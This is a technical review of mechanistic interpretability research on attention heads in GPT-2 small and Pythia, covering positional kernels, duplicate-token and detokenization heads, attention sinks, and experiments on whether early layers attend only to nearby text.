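In each example, the attended word could help predict what comes next: the letters "SA", the state of Georgia, or a verb that fits "prospects". None of these heads spreads its attention widely at such moments, and their rules are more specific than "attend to the previous token".

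The top examples can make a head seem more specialised than it is, because they show only where its attention was strongest. Vig and Belinkov note that most heads responded to several kinds of pattern. One of the top sentences for head 11.2 also contains "born in Towson, as well as", where no state or country follows the comma. The head attends to the place name anyway, since the model has no access to the words that come later.

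García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) later tested, in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, whether the acronym head's attention matters to the prediction. They wrote 800 prompts with invented three-letter acronyms, such as WVZ for "Wreck Vibe Zipper", which the model could not have memorised. They ran GPT-2 small on an altered prompt in which a different word supplied the next letter, then inserted one head's output from that run into a run on the original prompt. If the head matters, the correct letter's lead over the other letters shrinks.

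The four heads with a clear effect on all three letters were 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. They attend from the latest letter of the acronym to the initial of the next word and raise the probability of that initial. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside a group of eight with its average, the model predicted the acronyms as well as before.

The same experiments showed that head 10.10 also attends often to the end of the previous word and carries information about the previous letter of the acronym. So Vig and Belinkov's description was correct but incomplete.

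They suggest that head 11.10 attends to the main noun to help predict the verb, but this explanation is less certain. In sentences with two people's names, *Interpretability in the Wild* found that the head lowers the probability of the name it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies this as part of a more general behaviour, in which the head reduces the probability of a word that has already appeared when the model is about to predict it again. When the head attends from "Germany" to "prospects", it might be raising the probability of a suitable verb or lowering the probability of a second "prospects", and the attention weight would look the same in both cases.

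*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists heads 10.10 and 11.2 among the backup name movers, which normally do little to predict names but take over when researchers switch off the heads that usually do it. Attention patterns from the intact model don't directly show this backup role.

### Roles found with sparse autoencoders

Kissane and colleagues examined what the heads contribute to the model's calculations, rather than starting from attention weights. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds the combined output of the layer's heads from a few components called features. Each autoencoder had at least 24,576 features, but often fewer than 20 were active at a time. A feature might represent that the text is about pets, or that the next word is probably "board" because "board" followed the current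 word before.

A feature can draw on several heads. Its vector therefore has one part for each head in the layer, and head k's share is

hₖ = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

where dₖ is the part that belongs to head k. For every head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and looked for a common theme in the texts that activated them. A few of the results are:

| Layers | Typical features | Examples of heads |
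|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, pairs of tokens and short phrases | 0.1 responds to "of", and 3.0 to repeated tokens |
| 4–9 | Grammatical constructions and increasingly abstract topics | 4.11 attends to the previous token, and 8.1 copies prepositions |
| 10–11 | Abstract topics in layer 10, mostly grammar in layer 11 | 10.10 completes capital letters, and 11.3 tracks long-range context |

The features become more abstract up to about layer 9 and then less abstract. The result for head 10.10 is well supported because it agrees with the example sentences and the acronym experiments, making three different methods in all. Heads 11.2 and 11.10 are not in the list of notable heads, so the evidence for their roles is weaker.

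The study also gives further evidence that early layers are not purely local. Head 0.9 has features that track context over long stretches of text, including headlines and numbered lists. Layer 11, the last layer, mostly contributes simple grammar.

Later layers were somewhat harder to interpret. The researchers examined 30 random features per layer and could explain 97% of them in layers 0, 2 and 4, but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11. These figures are imprecise because the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for layer 11 runs from 44% to 80%. A feature without an obvious explanation also doesn't imply diffuse attention, because a head could attend to exactly one token for a reason that nobody recognises.

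All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two different roles. Kissane and colleagues checked this for head 10.2, whose features involved both copying digits and completing web addresses. They switched off each head in layer 10 in turn and measured the loss on artificial texts for the two tasks. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

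Ten features are too few to prove that a head has only one role, and deciding whether those features are related requires judgement. The autoencoders represent what attention layers write into the residual stream, so they also do not explain how the queries and keys produce the attention pattern.

### How removing the first token changes the results

Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token because heads seemed to attend to it by default when no other token was relevant. Some heads gave it more than 97% of their attention on average, but heads in the first layers gave it little. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing a learned bias from the queries greatly weakens this attention sink. The paper focuses on layers 3 to 10 (4 to 11 in its own numbering, which starts at 1). The sink is weaker in layers 0 to 2 and in layer 11. Excluding the first token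 therefore changes the results more in the middle layers than at either end, which affects any comparison by depth.

Suppose that the tenth token of a sentence gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token. The remaining 0.2 could be spread evenly over the other nine tokens, including the tenth itself, or it could all go to the previous token. The two rows have these entropies, in natural logarithms, and average distances:

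| Where the remaining 0.2 goes | Entropy with first token | Entropy without it | Distance with first token | Distance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over nine tokens | 0.94 | 2.20 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| All to the previous token | 0.50 | 0.00 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

As with the hundredth token in the first section, removing the first token changes the evenly spread row from fairly concentrated (41% of the maximum entropy) to completely diffuse. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second covers only a fifth of the attention.

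The table also shows why someone might want to remove the first token. The two rows represent very different behaviour, but their distances are almost the same when it is included. Their entropies are also fairly close, for a reason that a general formula makes clear. If p is the share of the first token and H′ is the entropy of the rest after rescaling, the entropy of the whole row is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p)H′

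When p is 0.8, H′ is multiplied by 0.2, so the entropy of the tenth row must lie between 0.50 and 0.94, however the remaining attention is distributed.

Distances would be even less useful with the first token included. In a 28-token sentence, a head that attended only to the first token would have an average distance of 13.5, twice that of a head that spread its attention evenly. Ranking heads by distance would then largely rank them by how much attention they gave to the first token.

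But removing the first token makes faint attention look more important than it is. Skipping tokens that gave the first one more than 90% of their attention limits this for entropy, but it leaves few tokens in some heads. If the first-token share averages 97%, at most 30% of tokens remain, because each of them gives at least 10% of its attention to other tokens and the average over all tokens is only 3%. The entropy of such a head is therefore calculated from a minority of tokens at which it behaved unusually. It would be clearer to report the first-token share for every head, the entropy of the remaining attention, and the proportion of tokens used to calculate that entropy.

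Removing attention to the first token also affected the results for parts of speech. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's remaining attention came from nouns, verbs, punctuation and so on. In the first layers, the proportions roughly matched how common each part of speech was, because almost every token kept nearly all of its attention. In later layers, a token kept much of its attention only when the head attended to something other than the first token, so the measure indicates which words make a head active. The ten heads that attend most from punctuation are all in the last six layers. Head 11.2's behavior with commas is an example of such a preference.

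The parts of speech that heads attended to also changed with depth. The five heads that attended most to determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. A layer's average distance and entropy would not show either pattern.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found evidence against the assumption that attention to the first token is uninformative. A token generally attends less to the start of the text the further along it is, because more tokens compete for the same total attention, so later layers can use the amount to estimate roughly where the token is. When the researchers swapped the position embeddings of the first and third initials in their prompts, the attention of the acronym heads hardly changed. They then also swapped how much attention these two initials gave to the start of the text in certain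 other heads. Together, the two swaps moved the attention of head 8.11 from the first initial to the third when the model had to predict the first letter, and the second swap caused most of the shift. The effect on later letters was much smaller, probably because the model could use the letters already in the acronym to find its place.

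## The first layer of GPT-2 small: position and content separated

On short Wikipedia sentences, many heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small had high entropy. The first of these, layer 0, is the easiest to explain. Its input at each position is the sum of a learned token embedding, one for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and a learned position embedding, one for each of the 1,024 positions in the longest text the model accepts. From layer 1 on, the vector at a position also carries information from earlier tokens, so it differs from text to text.

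A layer-0 head's score for a pair of tokens depends only on the two tokens and their positions. Anyone who has the weights can calculate it without running the model. The rest of the text affects the attention weight only through the softmax, which divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores for all available tokens.

### Splitting the score

For a given query, the score is a dot product with a key, and the key comes from the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. The score is then also a sum of a position score pⱼ and a content score cⱼ. The softmax takes exponentials, which turns the sum into a product:

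Aᵢⱼ = exp(pⱼ) exp(cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pₖ) exp(cₖ)

where k runs from 1 to i. Both scores also depend on the query, that is, on the attending token and its position.

Suppose that a head's position score falls by 0.5 with each token of distance, and that one earlier token has a content score of 3 while all the others have 0. If this matching token is two places back, its total is 3 − 1 = 2 and its exponential is 7.39, compared with 1 for the current token. Ten places back, the total is 3 − 5 = −2 and the exponential is 0.14. The match is the same in both cases, but it wins easily in the first and loses to the current token in the second. Here are its shares of the attention in a text of 21 tokens, along with the results for two flatter slopes:

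| Fall in position score per token | Match 2 tokens back | Match 10 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The split is not quite exact in the real model because a step called LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size before attention, and the size of the summed vector depends on the token and position together. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) replaced the true sizes with approximations that keep the two parts separate. On 100 web texts, this typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to different positions. The error is small partly because token and position embeddings point in nearly unrelated directions. It also helps that the position embeddings vary only moderately in size after the first 100 positions, as Gibson (2025) points out in a short forum post, *Positional embeddings in GPT-2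 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) also splits the query and keeps the true sizes, which gives six terms instead of two. Two involve only positions, two involve only tokens, and two mix the position of one token with the identity of the other. The researchers removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. The mixed terms mattered less than the rest, so treating position and content as separate influences loses fairly little.

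### Three kinds of positional kernel

If every token in the text were identical, the content scores would cancel and only position would matter. Gibson calls the weights that remain the positional kernel:

Kⱼ = exp(pⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pₖ)

The actual attention is this kernel, multiplied by exp(cⱼ) at each position and rescaled to sum to one. The kernels in layer 0 depend only weakly on the current token, and they tend to move along with it, so that "three tokens back" has a similar weight wherever the head is in the text. They come in three types, which correspond to the three rows of the table above. A forum version of the work sorts the heads as follows:

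| Kernel | Heads | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | Mostly the last five tokens or so |
| Slowly decaying | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 | A gradual decline over about 50 tokens |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.11 | Roughly even over the whole text |

All of this comes from one researcher, but Kamoda and colleagues give some independent support. They calculated purely positional weights for every head by their own method. At position 500, the largest weight is around 0.2 in the three local heads and 0.01 to 0.02 in the seven slowly decaying ones. A kernel that falls to 37% of its height every 50 tokens would peak at 0.02, so the two calculations agree well.

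Their terms also show where the preference for nearby tokens comes from. One positional term rises almost in a straight line from the start of the text to the end. Since a token can only attend backwards, the highest value available to it is always close to its own position. The other term oscillates, but it is also high near the current token, and the softmax almost entirely suppresses the distant peaks. GPT-2 learned this penalty for distance in training, whereas some models have one built into their design.

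The rising line may also explain why the first layers give little attention to the first token. That token's position embedding is unusually large, so LayerNorm shrinks its negative position score towards zero, leaving the score relatively high. In a longer text, though, the scores of nearby tokens rise above it.

### Heads that attend to copies of the current token

The kernel predicts a head's attention only if the content scores are small. Kamoda and colleagues compared their positional weights with actual attention from position 500 in web text. Head 0.7 followed the prediction closely, but head 0.1 attended mainly to the current token. Head 0.1's token-to-token scores range from −47 to 127 and are highest when the two tokens are identical, while its position scores from position 500 span only about 40.

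Head 0.1 is a duplicate-token head, which attends to copies of the current token, including the current token itself. In text without repetition, such a head puts nearly all its weight on the diagonal and can be mistaken for a current-token head. The layer-0 head that had an average distance close to zero on Wikipedia sentences could well be a duplicate-token head too, because those sentences are too short to repeat many words and so would not reveal the difference.

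*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, a forum post by a single author, compares three duplicate token heads. Head 0.1's attention to copies decays exponentially with distance. Head 0.5 attends roughly evenly to copies anywhere in the text, although it groups some very common tokens together, such as the comma, the full stop and "and". Head 0.10 also attends more to nearby copies, but only about a quarter of its attention goes to copies at all.

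Two heads that match the same tokens can attend over different distances because their positional kernels differ. Suppose a name appears at the current position, 10 tokens back and 200 tokens back, and each head attends only to those three copies. With a uniform kernel, each copy receives a third of the attention. With a kernel that decays exponentially with a constant of 50 tokens, the shares are 54%, 45% and 1%. Only the head with the uniform kernel gives much attention to a name from an earlier paragraph.

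Other work supports the basic classification. *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 as duplicate-token heads in sentences with repeated names. Kissane and colleagues found that nine of the ten features with the largest share from head 0.5 concerned duplicates. There is less evidence outside the forum posts that the three heads differ in range.

According to the post, copying a token to a position that already holds the same token gives the model information about position. If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500 and head 0.5 splits its attention evenly between them, the head's output at position 500 contains the average of the two position embeddings. If the token occurred only at position 500, the output would contain only that position's embedding.

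Neurons in the feed-forward part of the layer can use this difference. The post's author calculated that the input to one of them, neuron 1168, rises by about 1.0 if the copies are on average 100 tokens away. This neuron tends to respond to terms that recur about once a paragraph but not to words that recur constantly. The author examined only this neuron closely and did not look at whether later layers use the result.

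### Six heads that average recent tokens

The slowly decaying heads produce the least informative heatmaps because their attention is spread thinly over the last few dozen tokens. Gibson argues that six of them (all but head 0.1) together summarize the recent text.

1. Their kernels are so similar that one shared kernel can stand in for all six.
2. The denominator of the softmax, Σₖ Kₖ exp(cₖ), is an average over many tokens, so it hardly changes from one stretch of ordinary text to another. A value measured on a single "calibration text" can therefore replace it.
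3. With the denominator fixed, each earlier token makes its own separate contribution, and the heads' combined effect on any neuron in the layer is

   Σⱼ Kⱼ × contribution(token j)

The second step depends on how broad the kernel is. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the denominator would be the variance of exp(c) times ΣKⱼ². For a kernel that decays over 50 tokens, ΣKⱼ² is about 0.01, as for an even average over 100 tokens. For the local kernel in the first example it is 0.24, as for an even average over about four tokens. The local head's denominator would fluctuate five times as much, so a constant would approximate it poorly.

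The resulting sum is close to a bag of words, a representation used in older text classifiers that records the words in a text and ignores their order. Swapping "dog" and "man" in "the dog bit the man" changes their weights by only 6%. Such a sum is useful for identifying the subject, style or language of a text, but not for working out who bit whom.

Gibson used the formula to search for neurons that respond to such properties, and selected more than 100 of the 3,072 in the layer. Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes British from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" raise its input, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The calibration text had not activated this neuron, so the evidence for its role must come from the weights. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code. The published examples are probably clearer than average, because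 Gibson told another language model to label the lists of tokens and leave out those full of odd fragments.

To test the approximation, Gibson compared the predicted contributions with the true ones on 1,000 web texts. For the median neuron, the correlation was 0.95, and the prediction did not account for 14% of the variance. The approximation is less accurate on texts with an unusual share of very common words. On a passage from the Bible, it consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron for religious text. Programming code shifts the denominators of heads 0.6 and 0.8.

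The test also replaced the current token with "the" at every position, so the result may be less accurate for other tokens. Nobody appears to have repeated the test independently. A forum analysis of the same weights is consistent with Gibson's account of the duplicate-token heads and of heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, but it describes several roles for the six heads instead of one. The long-range context features that Kissane and colleagues found in head 0.9, one of the six, do fit Gibson's account.

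If the account is right, broad attention in this layer is useful. A plot of the attention weights would not show this, because the information is in what the heads copy from each token, and the weights look much the same for text from a British newspaper and an American one.

### Joining word pieces

The local heads instead help combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization. For example, GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", and neither piece means much by itself. The first step is for "iens" to attend to "sap".

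Kamoda and colleagues looked for this step in the term that compares two tokens regardless of position. They fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated its score with every token in the vocabulary. In head 0.7, the two highest-scoring tokens were "sap" and "Al", which combine with "iens" to form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" to "Michael" and "Peter", and "chloride" to "aluminum" and "copper".

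They then measured how well each head's scores rank tokens that often come directly before the current one in web text. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what chance would give. The results look like this when grouped by kernel:

| Kernel | Average ranking score |
|---|---|
| Local | 0.7: 0.88; 0.4: 0.69; 0.3: 0.63 |
| Slowly decaying | 0.6: 0.79; 0.0: 0.73; 0.10: 0.62; 0.2: 0.55; 0.8: 0.44; 0.1: 0.40; 0.9: 0.40 |
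| Uniform | 0.11: 0.81; 0.5: 0.29 |

Heads 0.1 and 0.5 score below chance, which makes sense for duplicate-token heads. Head 0.11 ranks second, which is more surprising. Its content scores favour tokens that form common pairs, but its kernel doesn't favour the token directly before. It would attend to "Michael" from "Jackson" even if the two were hundreds of tokens apart. That might help it connect related words, but it is poorly suited to joining pieces of one word. Head 0.7 is the best candidate for that task because it combines the strongest preference for likely partners with a local kernel, as in the first row of the first table.

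The study appeared in the proceedings of a major computational linguistics conference, and its evidence for the attention step is good. But the researchers did not test whether the model then combines the pieces. They also note that single-token words need no joining, and that their analysis doesn't explain how the model turns the mechanism off for these words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the later steps by intervening in a model. Most of their experiments used Llama 2-7B, which is larger than the models considered here. They split words that the model normally reads as one token into two. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but failed to reconstruct "error" from "err" and "or". They copied the attention output of layer 1 at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final representation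 53% of the way towards the word in the first run. Copying the output of any part of layer 0 had no effect.

Nearly all of this effect came from the value vectors of the first piece. Copying the queries, the keys or only the attention pattern changed almost nothing. In both runs, "or" attends to the piece before it in much the same way, so the attention plots would look alike even though one word succeeds and the other fails.

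Busigin and Pinter found the same two-stage process in twelve models, with attention bringing in the first piece and the feed-forward part combining the two. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings and five to ten in models with learned position embeddings, the kind GPT-2 has. Layer 0 of GPT-2 small therefore probably only begins detokenization.

### How local the layer is

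Only three of the twelve heads in layer 0 are sharply local. Whether the seven slowly decaying heads count as local depends on the length of the text. Here are the values for the last token of a short and a long text, if the kernel falls to 37% every 50 tokens and content plays no part:

| | 28 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, slowly decaying kernel | 12.2 | 49.5 |
| Mean distance, even attention | 13.5 | 499.5 |
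| Normalised entropy, slowly decaying kernel | 0.996 | 0.71 |

In a sentence of 28 tokens, the average length in the Wikipedia sample, a head whose attention decays slowly with distance is almost indistinguishable from one that attends evenly. This explains much of the first layer's high entropy. On a long text, the same head keeps most of its attention within the last 50 tokens, so it would count as local, though it still wouldn't count as focused.

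The kernels of heads 0.5 and 0.11 are among the broadest in the model at any length, so the idea that early layers attend locally and in clear patterns fits heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 but describes the layer as a whole poorly. The forum version of Gibson's work also estimates kernels for the later layers. Many of the local kernels are in layers 2 to 4, where attention distances on the Wikipedia sentences were also shortest.

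## Pythia and GPT-2: do early layers depend only on nearby text?

From layer 1 on, attention weights show less reliably which tokens a head uses, because its input vectors already contain information from earlier tokens. Even if every head attended only to the previous token, a vector could depend on text ten tokens back after ten layers. Testing what a layer depends on therefore requires an intervention, such as removing the distant text and seeing what changes.

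### Cutting the text short

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind on how language models recall facts, includes this test as a side experiment. The series studies Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The researchers had noticed that early layers seemed mostly to assemble names from their pieces and responded little to the text before a name. They considered a stronger hypothesis, that the first 10–20% of layers (roughly the first three to six here) process nearby tokens in any text, not just in names, and that only later layers use text more than about ten tokens back.

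The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on a passage from the Pile and record the residual stream at one token after every layer.
2. Delete everything except the last few tokens up to that point, and run the model again.
3. Subtract the average residual stream over all tokens, m, from both recordings, r and r′.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the results at each layer:

   (r − m) · (r′ − m) / (‖r − m‖ ‖r′ − m‖)

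The third step matters because the vectors at different tokens share a large common part. Suppose this part has length 10, and two tokens add unrelated vectors of length 2 to it. Their raw similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, but subtracting the common part reduces it to 0. The squared similarity is easier to interpret because it is roughly the share of information that the two runs have in common. A similarity of 0.9 means they share about 81%.

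With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. It fell gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. But even in layer 0 it was below 1, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1. The Google DeepMind team calls this a "soft" specialisation. So nearby text explains much of what the early layers in this model compute, but they also depend on more distant text.

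The team also tested a less interesting explanation. Each layer adds only a small update to the residual stream, so the current token might dominate the early layers, and deleting any of the other text would then make little difference. When they kept only the current token and a start token, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even immediately after layer 0. The first layer therefore already brings in a good deal of information from the neighbouring tokens.

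The rise in the last layer suggests that dependence on distant text does not simply grow with depth. The team guesses that the middle layers store long-range information that later tokens will need, and that the model removes some of it at the end, when it only has to predict the next token. They had expected such a change to take several layers, so this explanation only partly fits the curve.

### Whether distant text enters later

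A commenter on the post argued that the experiment shows no specialisation by distance. The curves for five and ten tokens fall almost in parallel, so the model seems to use tokens five to ten places back in the same layers as the last five. The ten-token curve also falls mostly in the early layers. Only text more than ten tokens back can lower it, so distant text also appears to enter mostly in those layers.

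The authors replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence. They had claimed that early layers attend less to text 100 tokens back, and parallel curves are consistent with that. The commenter then asked why, in that case, the post did not include longer cut-offs.

A toy calculation shows what the curves can distinguish. Take a ten-layer model in which the current token contributes 1 unit of squared length to the residual stream. By the end, nearby text has added 2 units and distant text 1 unit, all in unrelated directions. In a mixed version, every layer adds the same amount of both. In a staged version, the first five layers add all the nearby text and the last five add all the distant text. If deleting text simply removes its contribution, the similarities are:

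| Text kept | Mixed, after 5 layers | Staged, after 5 layers | Either, after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Current token and nearby text | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

In the mixed version, the layers do not specialise, but the similarity with nearby text kept is still higher in early layers than in late ones, because less distant text has accumulated. From the first layer on, it is also higher than the similarity with only the current token kept (0.96 against 0.88). The team cites these two findings as evidence of specialisation, but both also appear without it, so neither establishes it. The versions differ clearly only in the second row halfway through, where the staged version stays at 1.

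The real curves for five and ten tokens fall from the start, which supports the commenter over the original hypothesis that the model uses text more than ten tokens back only in later layers. The curves don't refute the claim in the reply to the comment, because a cut at ten tokens removes text from both 15 and 500 tokens back, and losing either could cause the drop. A run with the last 100 tokens would separate the two effects. If the reply is right, similarity in that run should stay close to 1 through the early layers and fall later.

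After layer 0, the method also mixes direct and indirect influence. A head in layer 6 that attends three tokens back may pick up information that another head moved there from 60 tokens back. Deleting the distant text then changes the layer 6 head's output, even though that head attends only to nearby tokens. The feed-forward blocks can also amplify an earlier difference without receiving any new information.

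### Punctuation and common words

The curves show the median token, but the full distribution has a long tail of tokens whose early vectors changed a lot. These outliers were mostly punctuation and common words. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, word pieces and less common words had extremely similar vectors in the two runs. Common words such as "of" and "which" were noticeably less similar, and full stops, commas and line breaks were less similar still.

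One possible reason is that the model has to detokenize split words before it can do much else with them. A comma doesn't need this step, so the first layer can already use it to collect information from a wider stretch of text. Earlier research found that commas can summarise the sentiment of a clause, which may well be longer than ten tokens.

The method may cause some of the difference. The first full stop or line break in a text sometimes serves as a resting position, with an unusually large vector. Deleting the earlier text can turn an ordinary full stop into the first one, which changes its vector whatever the deleted text was about. The result for common words is also partly circular, because the team chose the 23 words by repeatedly looking for tokens with low similarity. This circularity affects full stops and commas less, because they are natural categories.

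### Attention to the last five tokens

The commenter suggested looking at how far back heads attend, which might settle the dispute more easily. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They propose that language models work in four overlapping stages: they combine nearby tokens, build features of the text, turn these into candidate predictions, and finally suppress what is irrelevant to the output.

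If the first stage exists, heads in early layers should attend more to nearby tokens than later heads do. An earlier version of *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested this by measuring the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens. It plotted this share against relative depth, so that the middle of a 12-layer model lines up with the middle of a 48-layer one. Attention was more local in the early layers. Its contribution to the residual stream, relative to that of the feed-forward layers, was also larger there than in later layers.

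The models include GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia in four sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion. A pattern found in both families is better evidence than a heatmap from one model. But a head's five-token share can fall either because the head attends more to distant words or because it gives more attention to the first token by default.

Suppose a head in an early layer gives no attention to the first token and 80% to the last five. A head in a middle layer gives 60% to the first token and divides the rest in the same way as the early head, so the last five tokens get 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. The middle-layer head looks much less local, even though it attends to other tokens at the same distances. In GPT-2 small, attention to the first token, known as the attention sink, is strongest in the middle layers, so it should lower the share of the last five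 tokens there, however the heads divide the rest of their attention.

Averaging over a layer's heads also hides differences between them. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Gibson found three local heads, seven slowly decaying ones and two uniform ones. Suppose that the local heads give 90% of their attention to the last five tokens, and ignore the effects of content. A head whose attention decays over 50 tokens would give those five tokens about 10%, and a uniform head would give them 0.5% in a text of 1,000 tokens. The layer's average would then be about 28%, far above the 0.5% from uniform attention, but it would come mostly from the three local heads, and no head would have a share close to it. With this mix of heads, layer 0 could have a high five-token share and still have a longer average attention distance than layers 2 to 4.

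### Deleting and swapping layers

In their main experiments, Lad and colleagues either delete one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged, or swap two neighbouring layers. They then compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model. These experiments do not involve attention weights. Without retraining, models keep 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. The early and final layers are the most sensitive, while deleting a middle layer does surprisingly little harm.

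In Lad and colleagues' earlier experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, making the models spread their predictions thinly over many words rather than settle on one wrong word. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

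They count the model's sensitivity to deleting the first layer as a sign of the stage that combines nearby tokens, but this is weak evidence about how far back the layer attends. Deleting a layer removes its feed-forward part along with its attention, and in Pythia the two run in parallel on the same input. The first feed-forward part therefore depends only on the current token. Without it, the later layers don't receive the kind of input they were trained on, which could ruin the predictions even if the first layer's attention heads did nothing useful.

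*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely affected the model's predictions. It also noted that the first layer is exceptionally important in image-recognition networks with a residual stream. These networks have no earlier and later tokens, so the first layer's importance probably has a more general cause than local reading of text.

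Swapping adjacent layers is a more direct test of whether their order matters. If a model had to finish processing nearby text before it could use distant text, swapping the two layers at the boundary should substantially harm its performance. In the middle of the models, swapping adjacent layers did even less damage than deleting one of them, which suggests that they do partly interchangeable work. But each swap moves a layer by only one place, so it would barely disrupt a gradual shift from nearby to distant text over ten layers.

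The two families also differ in the later half of the network. Lad and colleagues compared the outputs of attention layers before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, which are about the same size. In GPT-2 XL, a moved layer produced much the same output as before, which also resembled the output of the layer it replaced. In Pythia-1.4B, the outputs became nearly unrelated. The redundancy of late attention in GPT-2 therefore does not necessarily extend to other small models.

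### Models that learn how far to look

Some older studies made distance part of the model, so that training itself determined how far each layer could look. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks*, did so for machine translation. Before the softmax, they added a term to the score between tokens i and j:

−(j − Pᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²

The model predicts a centre Pᵢ and a window Dᵢ for each token, and σᵢ is half the window. With a window of 10 and before rescaling, a token at the centre keeps its full weight, one 5 places away keeps 61%, and one 10 places away keeps 14%.

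The windows widened with depth except in the first layer. This resembles the result for GPT-2 small, where the first layer is broader than the ones just after it. However, the study examined an encoder, not a causal model.

Yang and colleagues also offer only slight evidence that lower layers need local attention more. On a Chinese–English test, the standard model scored 22.59 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Adding the local term to the lower three encoder layers raised the score to 23.29, and adding it to the upper three raised it almost as much, to 23.22. Extending the term to the decoder, the part with a causal mask, made no real difference (23.27). They cite earlier work in which decoder attention already concentrated on nearby words.

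Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, tested causal models that predict text one character at a time. Each head has its own learned span z, and the model multiplies the exponentiated score of a character at distance x by

min(max((R + z − x) / R, 0), 1)

before rescaling the weights to sum to one. The constant R is 32. If z is 0, a character 16 places back counts half, and one 32 places back no longer counts. As z grows, the same sloping edge moves outwards. Training starts with every z at 0 and adds a penalty proportional to the spans, so a head has to gain something from a longer reach.

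In a model with 12 layers of eight heads and a maximum attention span of 4,096 characters, every head in the lowest five layers stayed at the minimum span, which covers five or six English words. A few heads in the higher layers reached back several thousand characters. Spans tended to be longer in higher layers but didn't increase steadily, and heads within the same layer could differ widely.

This is the clearest case of local early layers in a causal model, but the penalty affects how to interpret it. A span of 4,000 characters adds only 0.001 to the training loss, so longer spans in the lower heads evidently would have improved predictions very little. The result does not show that these heads would attend only to nearby text without the penalty. In the same paper's example from a standard model, one head attends to recent characters and another spreads its attention evenly over the whole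 context. A learned span is also an upper limit, so a head that can reach 4,000 characters back may still give most of its weight to the last 20.

Nearby text is especially important to a character-level model, which must build almost every word from its letters. In a variant whose attention span could change with the input, the span grew at the beginnings of words and in the middle of compounds, for example before the "l" of "overlook". At these points, the current word gives few clues to the next letter. A model that reads whole words as tokens has less of this work to do and may not need five purely local layers.

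The output of the fifth of these layers can depend on text 155 characters back, or about 27 words, rather than only on the nearest 32 characters, because each layer can pass information along by up to 31 characters. Cutting the text to the last five words would therefore change that output, even though every head in the five layers is strictly local.

Early attention can still matter when its span is short. *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019) rearranged a larger version of this model to put more of the attention near the bottom and more of the feed-forward parts near the top. The model improved slightly on one of the two standard character-level tests, by about 0.007 bits per character.

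### Windows in recent models

Several studies from 2026 return to the question, and they do not agree that attention simply shifts from nearby to distant text in deeper layers. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) narrows the attention window in deeper layers, the reverse of what Sukhbaatar and colleagues' models learned. The rationale is that lower layers have already carried the content of early tokens forward, so upper layers can get it from nearby positions. The method therefore leaves the first layers unrestricted, and it always keeps the attention sinks visible. Because it is designed to process long texts more efficiently, it is better evidence of which attention a model can do without than of where a model attends when unrestricted.

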